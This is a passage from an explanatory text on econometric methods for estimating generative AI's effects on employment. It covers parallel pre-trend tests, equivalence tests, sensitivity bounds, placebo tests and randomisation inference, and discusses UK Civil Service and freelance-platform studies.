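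Timing can help separate the two explanations, because AI cannot have caused a slowdown in graduate hiring that began well before the tools existed. Graduate occupations that AI barely affects would be a better test, but American data contain very few of them. A researcher who cannot tell the explanations apart can report both estimates. If the other assumptions hold and AI caused between none and all of the slowdown, the effect in this example lies between −4 and −6.

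## How much do parallel pre-trends prove?

A researcher can check whether the matched groups were changing by the same amount before generative AI arrived, whichever features she matched them on. If they were, the comparison is more credible, but a flat event-study plot makes this evidence look stronger than it is.

### What the test compares

Suppose there are two periods before generative AI, 0 and 1, and one after it, 2. A pre-trend test uses only the first two:

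$$E[Y_{i1} - Y_{i0} \mid D_i = 1] - E[Y_{i1} - Y_{i0} \mid D_i = 0]$$

A pre-trends test applies difference-in-differences to a period before generative AI arrived, comparing the change in an outcome in exposed occupations with the change in their matches. The difference should be zero unless the two groups had different trends or employers anticipated the technology. When the data include more early periods, each event-study coefficient from before the arrival is a comparison of this kind. Researchers usually count the test as passed if none of these coefficients is statistically significant.

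The parallel trends assumption is about the change from period 1 to period 2, but the pre-trends test does not use that change. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. A researcher who took the bar mitzvah, the Jewish coming-of-age ceremony for boys of 13, as the treatment would find parallel pre-trends and conclude that the ceremony makes boys taller.

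Exposed occupations could diverge from their controls for reasons other than AI, even if their earlier trends were parallel. If software firms depend heavily on cheap borrowing, their hiring may have kept pace with other firms' while interest rates were low and fallen behind when rates rose in 2022. The documentation of did, an R package for difference-in-differences, notes that trends can also differ beforehand and be parallel afterwards. The pandemic might have pushed two groups apart in 2020 even though they would have moved together after 2022. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes pre-testing as a plausibility check, not a proper test of the parallel-trends assumption.

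Checking for parallel pre-trends has some value because groups that moved together in the past probably respond to the same economic forces, but how much value depends on which forces were at work then. American interest rates rose between 2015 and 2018, though more slowly than in 2022 and 2023, so a pre-period that includes those earlier years better shows whether the groups respond similarly to interest rates than one that starts in 2020.

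### A noisy comparison passes more easily

The usual test assumes that trends are parallel and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. This limits false alarms to 5%, but it doesn't limit how often the test misses a real difference. Groups with different trends are more likely to pass when the data are less precise.

Suppose AI has no effect, but exposed occupations lose 2 percentage points of employment per period relative to the controls, both before and after ChatGPT's release. A researcher estimates one coefficient for the period before the base period and one for the period after it, each with a standard error of 1 point. The true values are +2 and −2, so each estimate is significant at the 5% level in about 52% of samples. The researcher therefore misses the trend nearly half the time and finds a false effect slightly more than half the time, about ten times as often as a 5%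 test should. By the third period after the release, the false effect reaches −6 points. More periods before the release would make a steady trend like this easier to detect.

Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how serious this problem is in published work. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could analyse 12 of them. Only one of the 12 reported a joint test of its early coefficients, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. For each paper, he calculated the linear difference in trends that the usual test would detect 80% of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. With trends that the test would detect half the time, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

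These 12 papers may have had unusually weak tests, because journals may prefer papers without a significant pre-trend. The calculations also assume linear trends. A difference that steepens over time is harder to detect in advance than a linear one and biases the later estimates more. The opposite is true of a difference that levels off.

In simulations from September 2026, Ghose Chowdhury (*Beyond the Illusion of Power*) generated artificial panels in which the treated group drifted away from the controls. With 1,000 units, a test for parallel pre-trends detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in only 63% of runs. That drift adds up to half a standard deviation over ten periods, about the largest effect that Ghose Chowdhury expects from a credible study. The test detected drift less often with fewer units. American data contain fewer than 1,000 detailed occupations, and matching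 discards some of them.

### Proceeding only when the groups pass

A researcher who drops the comparison when the groups fail the test, and reports an effect when they pass, creates a further problem. The samples that pass are not typical of the samples she might have drawn. Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, traces this to the base period, whose sampling error enters the coefficients on both sides of it. If $\hat\Delta_t$ is the measured gap between the groups in period $t$ and 0 is now the base period, then

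$$\hat\beta_{-1} = \hat\Delta_{-1} - \hat\Delta_0, \qquad \hat\beta_{1} = \hat\Delta_{1} - \hat\Delta_0$$

In the example, the true gap falls by 2 points each period. If chance makes the exposed occupations look 1 point better off in the base period than they were, the early coefficient shrinks from 2 to 1 and the groups pass the pre-trends test. The same error changes the estimated effect from −2 to −3. An error in the other direction would make the estimate less biased, but the groups would be more likely to fail the test.

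The average size of this distortion follows from a formula in the same paper:

$$E[\hat\beta_1 \mid \text{pass}] = \beta_1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_1, \hat\beta_{-1})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{-1})}\,\bigl(E[\hat\beta_{-1} \mid \text{pass}] - \beta_{-1}\bigr)$$

With independent errors of equal variance in each period, the ratio is one half. Among samples that pass, the early coefficient averages 1.18 instead of 2, so the estimated effect averages −2.41 instead of −2, which makes the bias about a fifth larger. In Roth's calculations for the 12 published papers, the extra bias was as much as 103% of the original bias for the first period after treatment, and 48% for the average over all later periods. The extra bias usually made the original bias worse. When trends really are parallel, passing the test causes no bias, because errors in either direction are equally likely to lead to a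 pass.

Ghose Chowdhury also measured false positives, using panels in which the treatment had no effect and the drift was 0.10 standard deviations per period. The comparison found a significant effect in 71.7% of all runs and in 24.9% of the runs that passed the test, still about five times the nominal 5%. The difference may overstate how much the test protects an individual study. If the figures pool panels of different sizes, as seems likely, the runs that passed came mostly from small panels, which produce fewer significant results of any kind.

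Borusyak and colleagues propose a pre-trend test that uses only untreated observations. It avoids this selection bias if errors are independent over time and have constant variance. Shocks to an occupation's employment often last for years, so independence is doubtful here.

### When matching makes the pre-trends parallel

Matching on past employment can produce flat pre-trends whether or not the parallel trends assumption holds. If a researcher pairs occupations that had the same employment in 2019, 2020 and 2021, the gap between the groups is close to zero in all three years. The flat line in the event study shows only that the matching worked. Weighting occupations to fit past outcomes, as in synthetic difference-in-differences, can have the same effect.

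Roth and colleagues show what happens to the assumption itself. When $X_i$ includes the outcome in period 1, that outcome cancels from both sides of conditional parallel trends, which leaves

$$E[Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 1, X_i] = E[Y_{i2}(0) \mid D_i = 0, X_i]$$

The assumption is now that, without AI, exposed occupations would have had the same *level* of employment in period 2 as controls with the same history. That is hard to defend because an occupation's exposure depends on its tasks.

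One remedy is to match on the early years of the pre-period and test for parallel trends in the later ones. A researcher with data starting in 2014 could match on employment in 2014–2018 and then examine the gap between the matched groups from 2019 to late 2022. The matching doesn't force that gap to stay constant, so a constant gap would be evidence of parallel trends.

Held-out years also expose regression to the mean. In the earlier example, half of each shock carries over to the next year, and a false gap grows towards 2 points. If the researcher matched on 2018 alone, 1.88 points of that gap would appear in the held-out years. If she measures later changes from 2022, only the last 0.12 points can enter the estimated effect.

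The drawbacks of this remedy are that the groups may be less alike by 2022 than if she had matched on recent values and that, for generative AI, the held-out years include the pandemic. She also has to choose the split in advance, because trying several and keeping the one with the flattest pre-trend would bring back the selection problem. Rice and Guerrini matched firms on the eight quarters before the firms adopted AI, so their finding of no significant pre-trend is weaker evidence to the extent that the test covers the same quarters.

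### Putting the burden of proof on the researcher

Equivalence tests reverse the presumption. The researcher chooses a threshold $U$ below which a difference in trends would be too small to matter, and the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large:

$$H_0: |\beta| \ge U \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\beta| < U$$

She can claim roughly parallel pre-trends only if the data reject $H_0$. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, suggest that a researcher who cannot justify a threshold should report the smallest one at which the data would still reject $H_0$. Suppose the one early coefficient is 0.5 points. The two kinds of test then respond to precision in opposite ways:

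| Standard error (points) | Usual test at the 5% level | Smallest supported threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass (t = 0.5) | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | Fail (t = 2.0) | 0.9 |

If the estimated effect of AI is −5 points, the precise study is more convincing even though it fails the usual test, because its data show that the difference in pre-trends is probably below 1 point. The noisy study passes the test, but its data are compatible with a difference of 2 points.

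When there are several early periods, Dette and Schumann offer tests of the largest coefficient, the average, or the root mean square. The average is suitable only when the coefficients all have the same sign, because positive and negative ones cancel. Coefficients of +3, −3 and 0 have an average of 0, but a maximum of 3 and a root mean square of 2.4. Regulators of medical trials often prescribe thresholds for such tests, but economists have not agreed on any. Researchers can always pass by choosing a generous threshold, so they should either set it before looking at the data or report the smallest threshold at which the test passes, next to the estimated effect.

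Equivalence tests solve the problem of low power, but Roth and colleagues point out that they do not make the confidence interval for the effect valid or remove the selection problem, and that it is still unclear what a researcher should do if her data fail the test. The tests also cannot detect a divergence that begins after treatment, as *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) emphasises.

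Mikhaeil and Harshaw's *In Defense of the Pre-Test* (2025) explicitly assumes that if the differences in trend before treatment are below an acceptable level, the differences afterwards are no larger. If the earlier differences exceed that level, the paper makes no assumption about the later ones and reports no estimate of the effect. Its confidence intervals allow for bias as large as the earlier differences, and remain valid in large samples even if a researcher reports them only after passing the pre-test.

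Mikhaeil and Harshaw applied this method to a 2009 Vietnamese reform that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. For cultural programmes and tap water, the provinces' earlier trends were similar enough to produce estimates, though with wider intervals than the conventional ones. For agricultural centres, the earlier trends differed so much that they gave no estimate. The method is appealing for studying occupations because it lets researchers conclude that no suitable control group exists. But it still assumes a link between past and future differences, which a new shock in 2022 would break.

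### How large a violation would overturn the result?

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed in 2023 to drop the choice between passing and failing. Their method allows trends to differ after treatment, limits the difference to a multiple of what happened before, and reports the range of effects that remains possible. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have opened between the groups by period $t$ without AI, measured from the base period. In the version that Bach and colleagues describe, the limit applies to the steps between consecutive periods:

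$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \times (\text{largest step in the pre-period})$$

If $\bar M = 1$, the groups may diverge in each later period by as much as they did in the earlier period when they diverged most. These divergences can all go in the same direction, so after $h$ periods the bias may be up to $h\,\bar M$ times the largest earlier divergence.

Suppose the largest step in the pre-period was 2 points and the estimated effect after three periods is −5 points. With $\bar M = 1$, the bias can reach 3 × 2 = 6 points in either direction. The true effect could be anywhere from −11 to +1 points, so we can't conclude that AI reduced employment.

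| Multiple $\bar M$ | Largest possible bias (points) | Range for the effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −8 to −2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | −10 to 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −11 to +1 |
| 2 | 12 | −17 to +7 |

The break-even multiple is 5/6 (about 0.83), so the conclusion holds only if later steps were smaller than that fraction of the largest earlier one.

Sampling error lowers the break-even multiple. If the estimate of −5 has a standard error of 1.5, the upper end of its 95% interval is about −2.1, so a bias of 2.1 points is enough to bring zero into the interval. The break-even multiple is then roughly 0.34, even if we treat the 2-point step as known exactly. Rambachan and Roth's confidence sets also allow for uncertainty about the earlier steps, so imprecise pre-period data widen the sets instead of helping the study pass.

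The multiple is hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the pre-period. Roth and colleagues note that a result that survives a multiple of 2 is impressive if other conditions were stable around the treatment date, but less so if a recession began at that time and was worse than anything in the pre-period. For generative AI, the conclusion can depend on which pre-period years are included. If the pandemic caused a step of 6 points in the example, including 2020 would allow a bias of 18 points after three periods, enough to make almost any finding inconclusive. Excluding 2020 might reduce the largest step to 1 point and raise the break-even multiple to 1.67, but calm years may be a poor guide to a period of rapidly rising interest rates.

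If the groups were already diverging steadily in the pre-period, Rambachan and Roth's other version extends that trend in a straight line and limits how far the later trend can depart from it. If exposed occupations were already losing 1 point per period, the line accounts for 3 of the 5 points after three periods, leaving an effect of −2. If the slope can also change by up to $m$ points from each period to the next, the remaining bias can reach $m + 2m + 3m = 6m$, so a slope change of a third of a point per period could account for the whole remaining effect.

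This is also why Roth (2024) notes that an event-study plot is more convincing when it has a jump or a kink near the treatment date, which a steady difference in trends cannot explain. If AI's effect built up gradually, the plot might show neither.

Other bounds do not depend on the size of earlier steps. Roth and colleagues describe a method that uses two control groups whose trends should lie on either side of the treated group's, for example because one is more sensitive to the business cycle and the other less. If employment fell by 4% in exposed occupations, rose by 3% in one control group and fell by 1% in the other, the effect lies between −7 and −3 percentage points. Bach and colleagues instead ask how strongly an omitted feature would have to predict both exposure and the change in employment to overturn the result. For comparison, a researcher can leave out a feature she has measured,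 such as the share of graduates, and see how far the estimate moves. This works even without a long pre-period, but she has to judge whether an unmeasured feature, perhaps sensitivity to interest rates, could be stronger than the measured ones.

### Drift in British public-sector hiring

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) studied 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. Eight language models rated how much of each advertised task AI could perform. The study then followed 949 combinations of department, profession and grade from October 2019 to March 2026. It related the number of posts advertised each month to AI exposure, measured from adverts that predated ChatGPT. The study had no unexposed control group, so its estimates compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones.

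For a job that typically advertised three posts a month, exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.4% fewer posts in the second year after the release, relative to the pre-period. The estimate changed little when Ledingham and colleagues allowed for a separate fall in administrative grades, which a government plan to cut staff had targeted. A check against annual headcount also gave a negative coefficient, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.165).

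Ledingham and colleagues then looked for drift within the pre-period. Compared with the first third, the coefficient on exposure was −0.76 in the middle third (p = 0.101) and −1.25 in the last third (p = 0.016). They conclude that the drift was concentrated in the last third. Only the last third differs significantly from the first at the 5% level, but the coefficient fell more between the first and middle thirds (0.76) than between the middle and last (0.49), which looks more like a continuing decline.

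They also repeated the main analysis with only the last 17 months before the release as the reference period:

| Period | Reference: October 2019 – November 2022 | Reference: July 2021 – November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 – October 2023 | −0.98 (p = 0.057) | −0.58 (p = 0.224) |
| November 2023 – October 2024 | −2.18 (p < 0.001) | −1.78 (p = 0.001) |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | −2.18 (p < 0.001) | −1.78 (p = 0.002) |
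| November 2025 – March 2026 | −2.41 (p = 0.001) | −2.01 (p = 0.005) |

Every coefficient moves by 0.40, because the new window changes only the baseline. The second-year decline shrinks from 10.4% to just under 9%, and the first-year decline, which was already marginal, is no longer close to significant. A later baseline removes earlier drift, but not any drift that continued afterwards.

Ledingham and colleagues argue that the drift cannot explain the later decline because it came before ChatGPT. But a decline that began earlier could have continued. The coefficient is about −1.63 in both the second and third years, measured from the last third of the pre-period. The largest step between consecutive thirds, which are roughly a year apart, was 0.76. With $\bar M = 1$, the bias can grow by up to that much each year, reaching 1.51 after two years and 2.27 after three. Before allowing for sampling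 error, the second-year estimate is slightly larger than the possible bias, with a break-even multiple of 1.08, and the third-year estimate is smaller, with a multiple of 0.72. If the drift had simply continued at its average pace of 0.60 a year, it would account for about three quarters of the second-year decline and all of the third-year decline.

Ledingham and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading, that the drift may reflect recovery from the disruption of spring 2020, when monthly vacancies fell from about 3,000 to fewer than 1,500 before rebounding. That spring falls in the first third of the pre-period. If they are right, the drift would probably have faded by 2023. The fall of 1.21 between the first and second years after the release is also larger than any earlier step, so something seems to have changed around the end of 2023, whether AI or another influence on Civil Service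 recruitment. The vacancy records go back to February 2018, and most departments appear in them before October 2019. Checking whether exposed jobs were already losing ground in those months, before the pandemic, would help to separate a recovery from a longer decline.

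## What can placebo tests rule out?

A placebo test repeats an analysis on a date, group or outcome that the treatment should not affect. If an effect still appears, something other than the treatment can produce one. For example, the Civil Service comparison could be run on the months before October 2019, when no chatbot could have affected hiring.

*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes two placebo tests from a study of Russian television in Ukraine. Areas with good reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so anyway. Good reception of Russian sports channels was not associated with pro-Russian voting. Reception of the news also made no difference among people with satellite television, who did not need the signal. If these areas had simply been more sympathetic to Russia, both tests would probably have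 found a link between reception and voting.

In studies of occupations, placebo tests that use a false date, a supposedly unaffected group or a supposedly unaffected outcome help to detect bias. Randomly reassigning treated status across occupations instead checks whether chance could have produced the estimate.

### A false date

In a placebo test, the researcher discards all data from after ChatGPT's release, pretends the technology arrived on an earlier date, and runs the same regression on the same occupations. An estimate near zero is evidence against the explanation that exposed occupations were already declining relative to the occupations they were matched with.

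A placebo test with a false start date should discard the data from after AI's arrival, because otherwise the placebo estimate will include AI's real effect. Suppose AI reduces employment by 6% from December 2022 and the data run to June 2026. If the test kept all the data and used a false date of January 2020, the estimate would be about −3.3%, because 43 of the 78 months from that date onward are months with AI.

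A steady drift biases the false-date estimate less than the real one. Suppose there are four years of data before the release, the false date falls in the middle, and exposed occupations lose 1 point a year. The averages before and after the false date then differ by 2 points. If the real comparison sets those four years against the next three and a half, the same drift biases it by 3.75 points. Even a false effect of 1 point could therefore indicate a bias of nearly 2 points in the real estimate.

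The false dates chosen for a placebo test determine which explanations it can address. Meng and Chen use May 2016 to May 2019 and find no statistically significant relation between exposure and employment growth. This counts against a long-running decline, but the period ends before the pandemic, so the test cannot address the pandemic's effects. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* compares the year to September 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier, which would reveal lasting damage from the pandemic. Neither a placebo test nor a pre-trend test can reveal a shock that arrived at the same time as ChatGPT, such as the layoffs at technology firms in late 2022.

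### A group that should be unaffected

A researcher can also keep the real date but replace the exposed occupations with ones that generative AI should barely affect, then compare these with the usual controls. If a gap opens between the two groups in late 2022, the cause may be something other than AI, such as falling demand for better-educated workers. This test can reveal some shocks that a test with a false date misses.

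A placebo test can rule out a rival cause only if that cause would also affect the placebo group. Comparing roofers with waiters would not reveal a slump in office work, because neither group works in an office. Older workers in the exposed occupations would feel the slump, but AI may affect them too, so the result is ambiguous whether or not the test finds a gap. For example, if a slump cuts their employment by 3% and AI raises it by 3%, the test finds no gap.

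### An outcome that should be unaffected

For this test, the researcher keeps the date and the groups but looks at an outcome that the rival explanation would change and AI would not. For example, if pay in exposed occupations fell because different people were answering the survey, the share of respondents who were married would probably have changed too. AI has no obvious effect on whether people marry.

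In the data behind *Practice Makes Perfect*, the married share of workers in exposed occupations rose by 2.5 percentage points relative to the controls after ChatGPT's release. The paper adjusts for marital status and does not present this figure as a placebo test, but the increase suggests that the make-up of the workforce was changing. AI could be responsible, since firms that hire fewer people in their twenties end up with a larger share of married staff. The share of workers under 30 did fall by 1.4 points relative to the controls, although that decline began before the release. Most labour-market outcomes have the same problem as placebos, because AI could change hiring, which soon affects pay, hours and the make-up of the workforce.

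### Reassigning treated status at random

Suppose a study has 40 occupations, of which 20 are treated, and its estimate is −5 points. The researcher picks 20 of the 40 at random, labels them as treated, leaves every employment figure as it was, and estimates the effect again. There are about 138 billion ways to pick 20 occupations from 40, so she makes do with 999 random draws. If $\hat\beta$ is the real estimate and $\hat\beta_j$ the estimate from draw $j$, the p-value is

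$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,j : |\hat\beta_j| \ge |\hat\beta|\,\}}{1 + 999}$$

If 19 of the 999 draws give an estimate at least 5 points from zero, then

$$p = \frac{19 + 1}{999 + 1} = 0.02$$

The added 1 counts the real assignment, which is also one of the possible assignments. Without it, a researcher whose draws all gave smaller estimates would report a p-value of zero. The p-value also depends a little on which assignments are drawn. Another 999 draws would probably give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, and more draws would narrow that range.

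This method is called randomisation inference, and the permutation test on three matched pairs was a small example of it. Its null hypothesis is that AI had no effect on any occupation, which is stricter than an average effect of zero. Each occupation keeps its whole employment history when its label changes, so the method does not need a formula for how shocks persist from year to year.

According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to calculating standard errors, such tests are not exact if treatment was not random or if the treated units differ systematically from the rest, for example in size. Roth and colleagues also note that random assignment is often questionable in difference-in-differences studies. Exposure to AI was not random, so the p-value here only describes how unusual the estimate is compared with the estimates from other lists of 20 occupations.

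### Why free reassignment is too lenient

Exposed occupations have similar tasks, so most of them belong to a few families, such as office support and computing. Random lists of occupations mix office and manual work much more evenly. In an invented example, ten office occupations each lose 5% of their jobs because of higher interest rates, ten manual occupations each gain 2%, and AI has no effect on any of them. The treated group consists of nine office occupations and one manual one, and the control group consists of the other ten. Employment falls by an average of 4.3% in the treated group and rises by 1.3% in the control group, so the estimated effect of AI is −5.6 percentage points.

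There are 184,756 ways to choose ten occupations from the 20. Only 202 of them give an estimate at least 5.6 points from zero, so free reassignment gives a p-value of 0.001. The researcher would correctly conclude that chance could not explain the result, but the cause is the slump in office work.

Suppose she reassigns treated status only within each broad group, always choosing nine office occupations and one manual one. All 100 possible lists give an estimate of −5.6 points. The p-value is 1 because the treated occupations did no worse than the others in their group. This test is stricter because every random list has as many office occupations as the real one, so the office slump affects them all equally.

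A regression can make the same restriction. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, three quarters of the variation in exposure changes is between 22 major occupation groups. The November 2026 version of the paper estimates that, between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by 8.20 log points for each standard deviation of additional exposure (standard error 1.92). When it compares occupations only with others in the same major group, the estimated fall is 9.72 log points (3.27). This estimate is less precise but no smaller, which is good evidence against a general slump in office work as the explanation.

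Restricting the comparison means that a group whose occupations are all treated, as may happen with computing, contributes nothing to the test, because treatment cannot be reassigned within it. The restriction also does not help with shocks that affect only part of a group. If firms moved customer-service work abroad but kept their other office staff, researchers using either version of the test could mistake the result for an effect of AI.

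### An experiment with imaginary laws

Placebo treatments can also test whether a study's standard errors are right. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, used survey data on the wages of American women aged 25 to 50 from 1979 to 1999. They picked a random year between 1985 and 1995 and pretended that half of the 50 states had passed a law that year. They then estimated the law's effect on wages with an ordinary difference-in-differences regression, and repeated this at least 200 times for each method. Because none of the laws existed, about 5% of the estimates should have been significant at the 5% level.

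| Data and method | Share of imaginary laws with a "significant" effect |
|---|---|
| Individual women, ordinary standard errors | 67.5% |
| Individual women, errors clustered by state and year | 44% |
| Yearly state averages, states resampled | 49% |
| The same, with laws that switch on and off at random | 5% |

The false effects averaged about 2% of wages, large enough to look interesting. The main cause was serial correlation. A state with unusually high wages in one year tends to have high wages in the next, and a law that stays in force covers a long run of such years. Clustering by state and year allows for a shock that affects everyone in a state that year, but still treats the state's successive years as independent. When the laws switched on and off at random, high-wage and low-wage years were split about equally between years with the law and years without it, and the problem disappeared.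 The false-positive rate was also lower with fewer years of data, at 20% with 11 years and about 5% with three. Having fewer states made little difference.

Monthly employment data can have the same problem in a more severe form. If the correlation between one month's shock and the next is $\rho$ and fades geometrically, the variance of an average over $T$ months is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right)\rho^k\right]$$

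With $\rho = 0.8$ and three years of monthly data, the bracketed term is 7.9. The 36 months then provide less information than five independent months would, and a standard error that ignores the correlation between months is too small by a factor of 2.8.

Bertrand and colleagues tried several remedies. Modelling the correlation still left a false-positive rate of 24%. Clustering by state, which treats each state's whole history as one unit, worked well with 50 states but less well with few. Averaging the data into one period before the law and one after, and adjusting for the small number of observations, worked even with about ten states. They also suggest comparing the estimate for a real law with the estimates for the imaginary ones, a method called randomisation inference.

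In studies of generative AI, clustering by occupation, rather than by occupation and month, is the equivalent of clustering by state. *Practice Makes Perfect* clusters its 315,930 observations into 253 occupations. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) also clusters by occupation. Its data on job advertisements contain 4,165 monthly figures from only 85 occupation groups.

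Clustering by major group would also allow for shocks that hit a whole group of related occupations, but it leaves only 22 clusters, of which perhaps a handful are treated. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that in such cases most methods produce false effects far more often than they should, while its preferred method, a form of bootstrap, usually produces them less often than it should.

### A study that passed one placebo test and failed another

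*Practice Makes Perfect* estimates how generative AI changed the return to schooling, the rise in pay that goes with one more year of education. Before ChatGPT, the return in the most exposed quarter of occupations was 7.5 log points. It then fell by 0.55 log points (standard error 0.19) relative to the least exposed quarter.

A false-date test that placed the event in January 2020 and used only data from 2018 to 2021 gave an estimate of −0.02 (0.22). This is evidence that neither an earlier drift nor the start of the pandemic produced the result. The test cannot rule out the rise in interest rates or the layoffs at technology firms, because its data end before both.

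The paper also compared the second-lowest quarter of occupations with the lowest, treating both as unaffected by AI. The return to schooling fell by 0.49 log points (0.18), almost as much as in the most exposed quarter. The paper attributes this to a trend that began before ChatGPT. A pre-trend test supports that explanation, since it detects a difference in earlier trends in this comparison (p = 0.03) but not in the main one (p = 0.90).

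That explanation leaves some doubt about the schooling result. Both comparisons use the same control group, so subtracting one from the other suggests that the return to schooling fell by only about 0.06 log points more in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the second-lowest. When the paper divides occupations into fifths and compares each with the least exposed, the estimates are −0.47, −0.48, −0.30 and −0.61 in order of exposure. An effect of AI should increase more clearly with exposure. The return may have fallen in almost all occupations except the least exposed, where it was only 1.7 log points to begin with.

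The paper's finding on experience holds up better. For workers with three years of experience, the return to another year rose by 0.26 log points (0.10) in the most exposed quarter, compared with −0.06 (0.12) with the false date and 0.03 (0.07) in the placebo group. The estimated change also generally rises with exposure across the fifths. However, the 0.26 estimate falls to 0.06 (0.08) with the exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues.

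### How much is a pass worth?

The false-date estimate is −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to +0.41, so the data are compatible with a bias four fifths the size of the main estimate. The main estimate is significant and the false-date estimate is not, but that alone doesn't show that the two differ. The difference between them is −0.53, with a standard error of about 0.29 if we treat them as independent, which falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

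*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* has a more informative placebo test for workers under 30. The placebo estimate is −0.70 log points (standard error 2.06). Its 95% interval runs from −4.7 to +3.3, which excludes a bias as large as the real estimate of −8.20. The two estimates differ by 7.5 log points, with a standard error of about 2.8.

Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to express what a pass is worth. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a sound design fails the test and $p_1$ the probability that a flawed one does. After a pass,

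$$\text{odds that the design is sound} = \text{earlier odds} \times \frac{1 - p_0}{1 - p_1}$$

If a sound design fails the placebo test 5% of the time ($p_0 = 0.05$) and a biased one fails 80% of the time ($p_1 = 0.8$), a pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 4.75. This raises an even chance of being sound to 83%. If a biased design fails only 10% of the time ($p_1 = 0.1$), the chance rises only to 51%. The false-date test in *Practice Makes Perfect* would detect a bias as large as the paper's main estimate about 70% of the time, and a bias half that size about 24% of the time. Passing it multiplies the odds of no bias by 3.2 relative to the larger bias, but by only 1.25 relative to the smaller one.

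A null result for the real date of generative AI's arrival needs the same care. Hartley and colleagues estimate that job advertisements fell by 2.7% for every ten percentage points of predicted AI adoption, with a standard error of 2.7. They conclude that the data rule out falls of more than about 8%, but a fall of 5% remains possible.

The number of tests also matters, because some placebo estimates can be significant by chance. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports 30 placebo estimates for groups defined by age and education. Two are significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. One of these is a large rise of 6.27 log points (2.13) in the number of graduates aged 50 to 64. For graduates of all ages, the placebo estimate is +2.28 and the real estimate is +2.83, and the paper acknowledges that graduates' gains may partly continue an older trend.

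Dreber, Johannesson and Yang point out that researchers have an incentive to report only placebo tests that find no significant effect, so readers may never see the ones that failed. This is the reverse of the usual temptation to report only significant effects. Readers have more reason to trust a passed test if the researcher chose the false date and the placebo group before looking at the outcomes and reported every result.

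The table shows which explanations survive each test, assuming that the test was precise enough to detect a bias that matters.

| Test | A null result counts against | Explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| False date before the pandemic | A long-running decline in exposed occupations | The pandemic, and the interest rates and technology layoffs of 2022 |
| False date of January 2020 | Earlier drift and disruption from the pandemic | Shocks from 2022 onwards |
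| Group that should be unaffected | Shocks in 2022 that also reach that group | Shocks specific to exposed occupations, or an effect of AI on the group that hides a shock |
| Outcome that should be unaffected | Changes in the survey or workforce that would also alter that outcome | Causes that affect only employment or pay |
| Free reassignment | Chance shocks to single occupations | Shocks to whole families of occupations, such as a slump in office work |
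| Reassignment within broad groups | Chance shocks, and shocks common to a broad group | Shocks to the exposed occupations within a group, such as moving customer service abroad |

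## What did matched comparisons of freelancers find?

Some of the earliest evidence on generative AI and work comes from online freelance platforms, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Contracts are short, so demand can change quickly. A client can replace a freelance copywriter with ChatGPT just by no longer posting jobs, without having to lay anyone off as an employer would. Platforms also record the date and price of every job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, give both reasons for studying Upwork, one of the largest platforms. Their results and those of two similar studies cover only the first five to ten months after ChatGPT's release.

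### A comparison of 1,082 submarkets

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected 1.6 million jobs posted on a large platform between September 2021 and August 2023. Clients tag each job with the skills it needs. The researchers set aside jobs with image-related tags, then used a language model to convert each remaining combination of tags into a list of numbers, so that similar combinations had similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped the combinations into 1,082 submarkets.

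They identified the treated submarkets by matching each tag to the most similar of 774 occupations in an index of exposure to language models, a 2023 variant of the abilities index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Each submarket's score is the average of its tags' scores. The cutoff for treatment was the median score of the 301 occupations that matched at least one tag. Because most clients on the platform want text or code, this cutoff put 917 submarkets in the treated group and only 165 in the control group.

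The outcomes are monthly totals for each submarket, in the form $\ln(y+1)$ so that months with no activity can stay in the data.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | −0.221 | 0.032 | −20% |
| Bids | −0.168 | 0.048 | −15% |
| Value of completed contracts | −0.315 | 0.090 | −27% |
| Bids per job | +0.138 | 0.036 | +15% |

Liu and colleagues read the first coefficient as a 22.1% fall in jobs, but exponentiating it gives about 20%. Bids fell less than jobs, so freelancers faced more competition for the remaining work. Jobs fell more in a high-exposure group (−0.258) than in a medium-exposure group (−0.183), each compared with the least exposed submarkets.

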